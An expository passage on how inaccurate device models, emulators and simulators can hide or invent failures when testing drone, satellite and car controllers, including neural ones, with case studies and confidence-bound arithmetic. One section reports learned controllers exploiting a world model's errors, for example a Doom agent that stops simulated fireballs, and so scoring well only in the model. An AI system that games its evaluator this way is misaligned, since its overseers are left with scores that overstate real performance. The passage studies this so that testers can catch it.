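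Contradictory readings can also keep the controller from running normally. Many state estimators reject sensor data that disagree with their predictions. If the gyroscope and accelerometer readings come from unrelated parts of the fuzzer's input, the estimator may reject most of them and the firmware may switch to a fallback mode. The test then finds no fault in the neural network because the network has hardly been used.

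### One controller with two delays

Timing errors are easiest to see in a textbook example. Suppose a controller moves a drone along a line towards a target. It sets the drone's speed from its distance to the target, but the measurement is τ seconds old:

speed now = −k × position τ seconds ago

The constant k sets how strongly the controller reacts. With a delay of τ, the drone settles at the target only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57. At that limit, it swings back and forth forever by the same amount. To see why, let the position be sin(ωt), so that the speed is ω cos(ωt). The controller commands a speed of −k sin(ωt − ωτ), which equals k cos(ωt) when ωτ is π/2. The two speeds are equal if ω equals k, so the limit is kτ = π/2.

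Now let k be 10 per second. The device model has a delay of 0.05 seconds and the real device has one of 0.2 seconds. In both cases, the drone starts at rest one metre from the target:

| | Device model | Real device |
|---|---|---|
| kτ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Position when the first new measurement takes effect | 0.5 m | −1 m |
| Furthest point beyond the target | −0.04 m | −1.5 m |
| What happens next | The drone settles at the target | It swings back to 2.1 m, and the swings keep growing |

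The controller keeps commanding 10 metres per second towards the target until a new measurement arrives. By then, the drone in the model has flown halfway to the target, but the real drone has flown one metre past it. Each full swing of the real drone is then about 1.9 times as large as the one before.

The test would miss the failure even if every register value, interrupt and line of code in the model were correct. The extra delay might come from a filter, a radio link, slow motors or a PLC's scan cycle. A tester could increase the simulated delay until the drone no longer settles, which here happens at 0.157 seconds, but would still need to measure the real delay.

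A test can also be too short to reveal the failure. On the real device in this example, a disturbance of one centimetre would take about five seconds to grow to a metre, so a fuzzer whose input lasts only a fraction of a second would stop long before then.

*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) describes a neural network that controlled a drone's motors directly. The drone performed worse in reality than in simulation. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the motor speeds measured in the fastest flight didn't match the simulator's simple model of motor delay.

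### Weak batteries, vibration and stuck sensors

In the brushless Crazyflie model by Gräfe and colleagues, a motor at full command always reaches the same speed. On the real drone, the battery's voltage falls during flight and drops further whenever the motors work harder. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) keeps that model's thrust curves but makes the motor speed depend on the voltage as well as the command.

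The drone's firmware compensates for a falling voltage by raising the motor commands, which works only until a motor reaches its limit. Suppose a sharp turn requires 90% of full power from three motors and 110% from the fourth. The firmware subtracts the excess from all four, leaving 80%, 80%, 80% and 100%. The drone can still turn, but it loses lift. A simulated drone whose battery is always full may never reach this limit, so a controller could pass the test even if it can't pull out of a fast descent late in a flight.

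Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also gave the neural controller the battery voltage as an input. On the real drone, this reduced tracking error by 15.3% compared with a controller that had the same thrust limit but no voltage reading. In simulation, tracking on a difficult circle got worse when they replaced the voltage reading with a recording from a battery in a different condition. A tester who replays recorded voltages could cause the same mismatch by accident.

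A device model's average prediction error is a poor guide to which conditions a safety test can leave out. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adding battery voltage to a learned flight model of a Crazyflie drone changed the model's prediction error by less than 1%, possibly because the other inputs already reflected the voltage. But the drone became uncontrollable at low voltage, with both the learned controllers and the built-in PID controllers.

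The model may also leave out forces. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Quadcopter control* (2023) identifies turning forces missing from the simulator as a significant cause of the difference between simulated and real flights. The researchers trained the network with constant disturbances of this kind, and the drone estimated the actual disturbance in flight.

A device model that treats a drone's airframe as perfectly rigid can hide failures caused by vibration. If a gyroscope without a filter takes 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 990 cycles a second looks like a slow rocking of ten cycles a second. The controller may try to correct this movement, which isn't happening. A rigid airframe doesn't vibrate, so the model never produces such readings.

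Each reading from a stuck sensor looks normal, so the driver accepts it and a neural network computes a command from it as usual. Some firmware checks whether a reading has stopped changing, but a model of a healthy sensor never triggers that check.

### Beyond the recorded or training data

Even a model with all the right parts can be accurate in only some conditions. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026) gives the example of the Phoenix, a drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. Researchers determined its aerodynamic coefficients mainly from hovering, so the published model is less valid in forward flight. A controller that loses control of the real drone as it tilts forward could still pass a test that uses this model.

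Learned models can be least accurate for weak controllers, which are the ones a safety tester most needs to reject. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates predicted by world models with those from a conventional robot simulator, using four controllers and three tasks at two levels of difficulty. An earlier world model often showed completed grasps where the grasp had failed. According to the line fitted to its results, it would rate a controller with a true success rate of 10% at about 18%, but one with a true rate of 90% at about 91%. *DreamTrue*'s own model removed most of this bias, although its predictions were still off by seven percentage points on average.

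### Training on the model that gives the test

Training adds another danger because it favours any behaviour that scores well in the model, including behaviour that works only because of the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early example in *World Models*. They trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs, using data from 10,000 games played with random actions. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game.

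In some games, the controller moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned game more or less random, and they trained a controller at each of five settings. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute:

| Randomness setting | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
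|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with the best score in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than moving at random, which scored 210. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so a high score required no skill. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such a controller as optimised against "the quirks of a neural network".

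Conventional simulators also have this problem. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows mathematically that choosing the controller that performs best in an inaccurate simulator tends to overestimate its real performance, even if the simulator's errors average to zero. Suppose two controllers would both score 50 on the real device, and the simulator independently rates each one 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. At least one scores 60 in three cases out of four. If the developer always picks the higher score, that score averages 55, although the chosen controller would still score only 50 on the real device. With ten such controllers, the average is almost 60.

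Retesting the chosen controller in the same simulator would give the same inflated score. Likewise, PX4's neural network was trained with a motor time constant that was probably inaccurate, and a simulated test with the same constant could not have revealed this.

More recent work on robots shows the same problem in much larger models. In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a world model generated a successful grasp where the real robot failed. Training then rewards the controller for a success that never happened. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same risk. The model's predictions also become less reliable as the controller changes, because the controller starts to make movements that were rare in the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained their world model on 1,500 recordings, trained the controller in it, and then updated the model with 1,000 recordings of the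 new controller. *WoVR+* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) measured how much a world model's errors can reduce a controller's success rate on a real robot. The researchers trained one controller in the original world model and another in a version corrected with simulated examples of different actions from the same starting state. In 200 real trials each, the first controller succeeded 46.0% of the time and the second 76.5%. The operator didn't know which controller was running.

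### Failures without a crash

A tester can miss a failure even when the device model reproduces it correctly. Most fuzzers watch for crashes, and embedded devices often keep running after a serious memory error. Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018), in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, planted five kinds of memory error in each of two software libraries. They triggered all ten on four devices with ARM processors:

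| Device | Immediate crash or reboot | Later crash, or hang | Wrong results | No visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small computer with desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router with embedded Linux | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Internet camera with a simpler operating system | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Microcontroller board without an operating system | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The microcontroller board is the device most like a simple flight controller, and none of the ten errors made it crash immediately. In a separate fuzzing experiment, Muench and colleagues checked after every input whether the board still gave the expected reply. This check caught only two of the five kinds of error.

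The researchers then ran the firmware in an emulator with six automatic checks, such as whether the program writes outside a reserved block of memory. Together, the checks caught every planted error, and the fully emulated firmware still processed more inputs per hour than the real board as long as few of the inputs caused memory errors. But the checks need extra information about the firmware. One needs the size and position of individual variables, for example. *Discovery and Identification of Memory Corruption Vulnerabilities on Bare metal Embedded Devices* also notes this weakness.

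A silent memory error can cause a control fault. Feng and colleagues showed that the bugs they found in the PLC's firmware could change the stored settings of its PID controllers. The program would keep running, but with a badly tuned controller.

Memory checks can't detect a neural network that steers the wrong way. Muench and colleagues note that testers can recognise a wrong result that causes no crash only if they know the correct output for each input, which security testers seldom do. This is harder for a controller because many different motor commands may be acceptable at a given moment, so it is easier to judge what happens to the machine.

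### Judging the machine's motion

A physical test criterion sets limits on the machine's behaviour. For a drone, it might require that after a gust the drone stays within one metre of its target, never tilts by more than 45 degrees, and returns to within ten centimetres in three seconds. For a tank, it might require the level to stay between 10% and 90% under every expected demand. In the delay example, the drone would exceed the one-metre limit on its first overshoot and fail the test, provided the model had the right delay.

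Developers already use such limits in training. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues stop a simulated flight and count it as a failure if the drone strays too far from its path or leaves the flight area. In races, missing a gate, leaving the permitted corridor or touching an obstacle also counts as a failure.

Amiri warns that a small average error does not prove that a drone has reached its destination. A drone that spends 59 seconds five centimetres from its path and one second three metres away has an average error of just under ten centimetres, but it could crash during that second. The tester therefore needs the largest error as well as the average.

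Amiri also measures errors against the simulator's true position, which the navigation software never receives. If the test used the drone's own position estimate instead, an error in the estimator could make a drone that was metres off course appear to be on target.

### False alarms and impossible inputs

Inaccurate models also produce failures that the device would not have. *EmbedFuzz* found that three of the bugs reported by Fuzzware arose only from how Fuzzware models interrupts. *Ember-IO* (2023), another firmware fuzzer, found six new causes of crashes, two of which its developers classed as false alarms. In the delay example, swapping the two delays would make a good controller appear unstable. An engineer might then halve k, making the drone react more slowly than necessary.

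Reducing missed failures can increase false alarms. After Xu and colleagues retrained their world model, it scored 38% of successful attempts as failures, up from 31%. On a different set of tasks, the model predicted failure for almost every attempt, so it scored only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures.

False alarms can also hide real failures. If a simulated flight ends in a crash that could not happen to the real drone, the test misses any failure that would have occurred later in the flight.

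Researchers disagree about whether to remove impossible inputs. Feng and colleagues leave them in, partly to cover the case of a compromised peripheral. Wang and colleagues object that the usual attacker controls only the packets that reach the radio. In their view, testing impossible inputs wastes effort on states the device can't reach and leaves the real routes of attack poorly tested.

Both arguments are reasonable, but for different attackers. If an attacker may control the radio itself, the test should include outputs that the radio could not produce in normal operation. If the attacker can only send packets, Wang and colleagues' restriction gives a more realistic result.

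Safety testers have another reason to keep some of these inputs, because broken hardware can produce readings that healthy hardware can't. A tank can't go from full to empty in one scan, but a cut sensor wire can make it appear to. Testing with that reading can show whether the controller would respond by running the pump until the tank overflows. Such a test should be kept separate from those for normal operation and should state the assumed hardware fault, so that an engineer can check whether the real sensor could fail that way.

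## How well do results obtained without the device hold on the device?

Few researchers run the same tests on a device model and on the device, which is necessary to measure how often the model gives misleading results. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots and counted 43 about testing in simulation, but only 13 about testing in the real world. Researchers have made direct comparisons for small drones, a satellite test bench and a model car.

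### Ten planted faults in a Crazyflie

In *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2023), Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio connected Bitcraze's Renode emulation of the Crazyflie to a Python model of the drone's physics, so the emulated firmware could fly the simulated drone in a closed loop. The firmware used classical PID controllers, not neural networks.

The researchers ran nearly identical firmware in an emulator, on the drone's own board with simulated motion (hardware-in-the-loop), and in a real flight. In the emulated set-up, a script advances a physical model of the drone by one millisecond, gives the new readings to an emulated motion sensor, raises the sensor's interrupt and runs the emulator until the firmware's clock ticks. In the hardware-in-the-loop set-up, a debugger halts the firmware whenever it is due to read the motion sensor, advances the same model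 by one millisecond and passes the readings to the firmware, bypassing the sensor's driver.

Each test lasts ten seconds. The drone rises to half a metre, moves 20 centimetres along one axis, then returns along that axis while moving 20 centimetres along the other. Mandrioli and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time. Two were real bugs that Bitcraze had already fixed, and the rest were based on published lists of common faults in robots. They judged each flight by how far the drone strayed from its commanded position.

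| Planted fault | Emulated chip | Real board, simulated flight | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands rounded to zero | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Position estimate starts 1.5 metres off | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Estimator uses inconsistent gyroscope data | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Accelerometer bytes swapped | Impaired | Normal | Impaired |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | Impaired | Normal | Impaired |
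| Firmware clock runs at 800 ticks a second, not 1,000 | Normal | Normal | Impaired |
| Two modules disagree on the units of a motor command | Impaired | Impaired | Normal |
| Estimator timed by the firmware clock, not the sensor | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Camera interval measured with a different timer | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Estimator overwrites values it still needs | Normal | Normal | Normal |

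Six faults impaired the real flight. Five of them also showed up with the emulated chip, but only three showed up with the real board, even though the board contains more of the real hardware. The emulated chip produced three false alarms, and the real board produced one.

The swapped bytes and axes were errors in the motion sensor's driver. The emulator includes a model of that sensor, so the faulty driver code ran there. On the real board, the readings bypassed the driver. Mandrioli and colleagues note that special test hardware connected to the board's input pins could have avoided this bypass.

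The slow clock went unnoticed in both simulated set-ups because the physical model advanced by one millisecond per tick of the firmware's clock. When the clock slowed down, the simulated world slowed with it, whereas a real drone falls at the same speed whatever its clock does. In real flight the effect was small but measurable. The error score rose from 202 to 245, more than the rise of 20 that the researchers accepted as normal variation.

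Two of the false alarms came from Renode's timekeeping. Running the emulator for one millisecond did not always advance the firmware's clock by one tick, so parts of the program that used different clocks fell out of sync. The third involved a variable that the real drone writes but never reads. Both simulated set-ups read it to decide whether the drone was in the air. Mandrioli and colleagues point out that a developer could also find this alarm useful because it reveals dead code.

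The last fault in the table made the estimator's equations wrong, but even the real drone flew normally because feedback corrected the error. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that the fault might still matter in wind. So a successful flight on the real device is also limited evidence.

Mandrioli and colleagues found that their more realistic set-ups did not always reveal everything that the less realistic ones did. Engineers often expect them to, and rank set-ups by realism. For example, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, order their drone tests by increasing fidelity, from software-in-the-loop to real flights. Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making the set-ups as different from one another as possible, rather than each as detailed as possible. If a fault then appears in one set-up but not in another,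 the difference also helps to locate it.

Each emulated test took up to 12 hours to run, compared with less than a couple of hours for each test on the real board, according to a guide to reproducing the study (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2025). At 12 hours, emulating a ten-second flight is about 4,300 times slower than real time.

The study covers one drone and one short manoeuvre, and the researchers chose the mix of faults, so five out of six is not a general detection rate. The reasons for the missed faults apply more widely, because a neural controller in the same firmware would also receive swapped bytes or run on a slow clock, and the same set-ups would hide those faults.

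### Six simulated failures tried on a real drone

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, started instead with failures found in simulation. Their fuzzer, SaFUZZ, changes a drone's flight mode at awkward moments, as a pilot or an automatic safety function might, and can add disturbances such as GPS noise. They used it to test Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that their own group had developed for PX4 drones.

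SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the researchers reduced these to 11 distinct cases. Three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the rules for deciding whether a test had passed. One was a fault in PX4, and the other seven concerned changes of mode or state in Drone Response.

The researchers tried six of those seven on a real six-rotor drone with the same software versions:

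| Failure in simulation | Result on the real drone |
|---|---|
| The drone ignored a command to land while hovering | Recurred: it began to land, then flew on to its next waypoint |
| It ignored the pilot's request for control during take-off | Recurred |
| It switched back and forth between landing and computer control | Recurred: the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash |
| It ignored a command to return to its launch point during take-off | Recurred |
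| After crossing a geofence, it ignored the pilot's request for control until it had landed | Did not recur |
| It ignored the pilot's request for control after a geofence warning | Did not recur: it responded at once |

A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or an automatic action when the drone crosses it. Chambers and colleagues blame an inaccurate simulation of the geofence for both mismatches. In the field, the drone also reacted to the boundary inconsistently and often earlier than expected. Testing in the simulator could therefore miss real geofence failures and produce false ones.

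Four out of six is 67%, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 22% to 96%. The sample also leaves out failures that were hard to reproduce. Chambers and colleagues did not fly the seventh case because they couldn't control the GPS conditions, and they left out the PX4 fault because the landing it required could have crashed the drone.

The SaFUZZ field tests included none of the tests that had passed in simulation, so the results measure false alarms but not missed failures. The developers' records offer a small check on missed failures. Over 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers found only one mode or state fault that already existed in the version SaFUZZ tested, and SaFUZZ had found it too. One fault is too little evidence to estimate how many SaFUZZ missed, but the records show that ordinary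 flight testing can overlook faults that a simulated search finds.

### Real reaction wheels on a simulated satellite

A satellite can turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy reaction wheels, which makes its body rotate the other way. *Real-Time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control* (Sakal, Nehma and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller for four such wheels. The controller adapts during operation by estimating how much of the commanded torque each wheel still delivers, but it is not a neural network. It had already worked in simulation and on an embedded computer with simulated wheels.

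The researchers introduced the real wheels in stages. At first, the real and simulated wheels received the same commands, but only the simulated ones affected the satellite's motion. This exposed an error in the wheel model. The real motors did not respond to currents below about 300 milliamps, and most of the controller's commands were smaller. Adding 300 milliamps to each command made the wheels' speed jump, so the researchers commanded speeds instead of currents.

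Next, the researchers connected the real wheels to the simulated satellite's motion. The physical model needed each wheel's acceleration as well as its speed. Calculating acceleration from the noisy speed measurements required a filter, and the filter's delay made the system unstable. They calculated acceleration from the commands instead, which solved the stability problem but meant that the simulated satellite no longer responded fully to what the real wheels did. They therefore couldn't test the controller's response to a fault by damaging or slowing a wheel, and had to imitate the fault by changing the commands.

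In the final stage, the controller ran on its embedded computer with the real wheels. Sakal and colleagues had to reduce two of its gains, the constants that set how strongly it reacts, from 10 to 1 and from 0.5 to 0.01. With the first gain at 10, the controller had commanded more torque than the wheels could produce, which stopped the test. With the lower gains, the satellite followed its commands, but the estimates of the wheels' condition took longer to settle.

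The new gains do not measure the simulator's error alone, because the researchers also changed the satellite. Its mass fell from 65 to 20 kilograms, and the new wheels had a higher maximum torque but a lower top speed. The unresponsive range below 300 milliamps is clearer evidence of an error in the model.

### Neural networks on a model car

The best comparison for learned controllers is in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which describes tests of three neural-network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, that steer a small car from camera images. The researchers built a simulated copy of an 11-metre indoor track. They trained each design once on simulated driving and once on real driving, and all six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track in the environment they were trained in.

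The researchers then altered the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Each network drove one lap under each of these 95 conditions, whatever the result in the other environment. Unlike SaFUZZ's field tests, this design can reveal missed failures:

| Network design | Laps without an error in the simulator | Laps without an error on the real track | Conditions passed only in the simulator |
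|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 of 95 | 29 of 95 | At least 14 |
| Chauffeur | 32 of 95 | 27 of 95 | At least 7 |
| Epoch | 18 of 95 | 23 of 95 | 0 or more |

The last column is calculated from the published totals for each group of effects. With blurred images, for example, DAVE-2 completed 15 of 25 laps in the simulator but only seven on the real track, so it must have failed on the real track under at least eight of the conditions it passed in the simulator. Altogether, at least 21 of the 88 simulated passes (24%) corresponded to failures on the real track.

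The simulated and real cars used separately trained networks, so this is not exactly the missed-failure rate of one controller. With only one lap per condition, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

The simulator also exaggerated the danger of patterns that the researchers added to mislead each network. Chauffeur failed eight of 12 such tests in the simulator and none on the real track. *Mind the Gap!* suggests that real images vary too much for the patterns to work reliably. A simulator can therefore understate the effect of one kind of disturbance and overstate that of another, so a single overall accuracy figure would be misleading.

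Even with unaltered images, the real cars followed less smooth paths than the simulated ones, although the networks' steering commands were similar in both environments. The simulator left out the delay between a command and the car's mechanical response, which may explain the difference.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) reviews learned systems that fly drones by following instructions in ordinary language. It reports that, in real tests, drones got stuck and collision rates were high even for systems that did well in simulation. No comparable study seems to exist for a neural controller in a PLC. In the closest work, Bytes and colleagues compared crashes of the same programs on a virtual machine and a small ARM computer, but not how well the programs controlled a process.

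### Checking a device model

SaFUZZ's field tests, like Feng and colleagues' replays of P2IM's crashes, covered only what had failed in simulation. Missed failures are among the tests that passed:

| | Fails on the device | Passes on the device |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the model** | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| **Passes on the model** | Missed failure | Confirmed pass |

**Replaying recorded inputs** is the easiest check. The tester records the commands sent to a real motor or sensor, gives the model the same commands, and compares the outputs. Sakal and colleagues did a live version of this in their first stage, running real and simulated wheels side by side. The method is good at finding errors in a single component, but it covers only the recorded conditions. It also doesn't show how an error would grow once the model's output affects the controller's next command.

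**Replaying failures on the hardware** identifies false alarms and confirms which bugs need fixing. Its main weakness is that testers are least likely to replay the most dangerous failures. Chambers and colleagues' pilot had to rescue the drone in one of the four tests that reproduced a failure.

To **compare closed-loop runs**, a tester lets the same controller operate the model and the real machine, then compares measures such as the largest error, overshoot and settling time. Feedback can hide a model's errors on an easy task, so the comparison should include demanding manoeuvres. In the Crazyflie tests without planted faults, turbulence near the ground disturbed the real take-off but was missing from the physical model. The fault planted in the gyroscope data made the drone swing in all three set-ups, but it swung faster in the real flight, which a tester would have overlooked by checking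 only whether each flight had failed.

Testers can plant known faults, as Mandrioli and colleagues did, to count missed failures directly without waiting for natural ones. How useful this is depends on whether the planted faults resemble those that developers make. For a neural controller, the planted faults might include swapped inputs, late readings and damaged weights.

**Matched trials** are the most direct way to estimate the rate of missed failures in normal use. The tester chooses tests at random, then runs each on both the model and the device with the same starting state and commands, regardless of the simulated result. If there is time for only a few hardware runs, *Mind the Gap!* suggests repeating the simulated passes in which the car strayed further, the car steered more sharply or its network was less certain than in the median run. This may find more missed failures per run,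 but the results no longer represent normal use.

A single mismatched pair can be due to chance. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied more than 5,000 simulated PX4 flights near obstacles. They note that the same scenario can pass in one run and fail in another, especially when it is close to the limit of what the drone can do. When Mandrioli and colleagues flew the real Crazyflie 30 times without a planted fault, four flights ended in an immediate crash, and they suspect a stuck part in the motion sensor. Repeating each pair several times helps separate this variation from a consistent error in the model.

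When results from the model and the device differ, replacing one component at a time can show where the problem is. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) uses six levels of realism to test a learned path planner that searches fields for weeds. The first level is the simulator used for training. Later levels add real weed positions, a map made from aerial images, and data collected in flight. At the last level, the drone flies with its real flight controller and camera. If performance drops between two levels, the tester can first check the components that changed.

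*Computing on the Fly* (2026) argues that closing the gap between simulation and reality requires knowing which differences affect safety and which affect only performance. A simulated propeller that is slightly too efficient may make battery-life estimates less accurate without endangering anyone, but the same error could affect safety in an emergency climb.

### Why 30 real flights limit what 3,000 simulated ones can show

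Suppose a neural controller completes 3,000 simulated flights without a failure, each with a different starting position and wind. If its true failure rate in the simulator were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%, and for any higher failure rate it is even less. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n runs without a failure give a limit of

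1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The tester now repeats 30 randomly chosen flights on the real drone, and all 30 succeed, so none is a missed failure. By the same formula, the rate of missed failures is below 9.5%.

Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or is missed by it. The real failure rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the two rates:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + missed-failure rate

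Here the limit is 0.1% + 9.5% = 9.6%. Each part has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. More simulated flights hardly change the result:

| Simulated flights without a failure | Matched real flights without a failure | Limit on simulated failures | Limit on missed failures | Limit on real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
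| 3,000 | 60 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The 30 real flights alone would show with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 9.5%. The simulated flights do not lower this limit unless the tester has other evidence that the model is accurate, such as measured delays and motor responses. They are still useful for finding failures to fix before anyone flies the drone.

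With no planted fault, the Crazyflie drone flew normally in both simulated set-ups, but four of the 30 matched real flights crashed. If these crashes count as missed failures, the estimated miss rate is 13%, with a 95% upper limit of about 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in which the drone will be used. The Crazyflie's simulated set-ups always give the same output for the same input, so running one test 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Running 3,000 different tests on the emulated chip, at up to 12 hours each, could take one computer about four years.

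### Simulated results as safety evidence

Developers of safety-critical systems traditionally present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system's risks are tolerable. Khatiri and colleagues write that this evidence can include simulations, analyses and test reports, and that a safety case typically reflects what the developers knew when they designed the system. This is a problem for a controller such as PX4's RAPTOR, whose weights can change while the firmware stays the same.

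Khatiri and colleagues write that traditional aviation standards require more thorough design and verification where the possible harm is greater. European rules for small drones set technical and operational limits but typically don't require as deep a safety assessment.

*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) shows how a developer can use the same tests in simulation and on hardware under two aviation software standards. The engineer links each test to a written requirement and runs it first on a model of the software, then on the real target computer connected to a real-time simulation of its surroundings. The second run can reveal delays and irregular timing that the first left out, but the aircraft is still simulated, so an error in its physical model could affect both results.

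A developer also needs to record which kind of test produced each result. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes giving every drone test a fidelity level from 0 to 3. Level 0 tests only individual software components, level 2 includes hardware connected to a simulation, and level 3 uses the physical drone in the real world. With these labels, a reviewer can see whether the evidence for a requirement includes any real flights.
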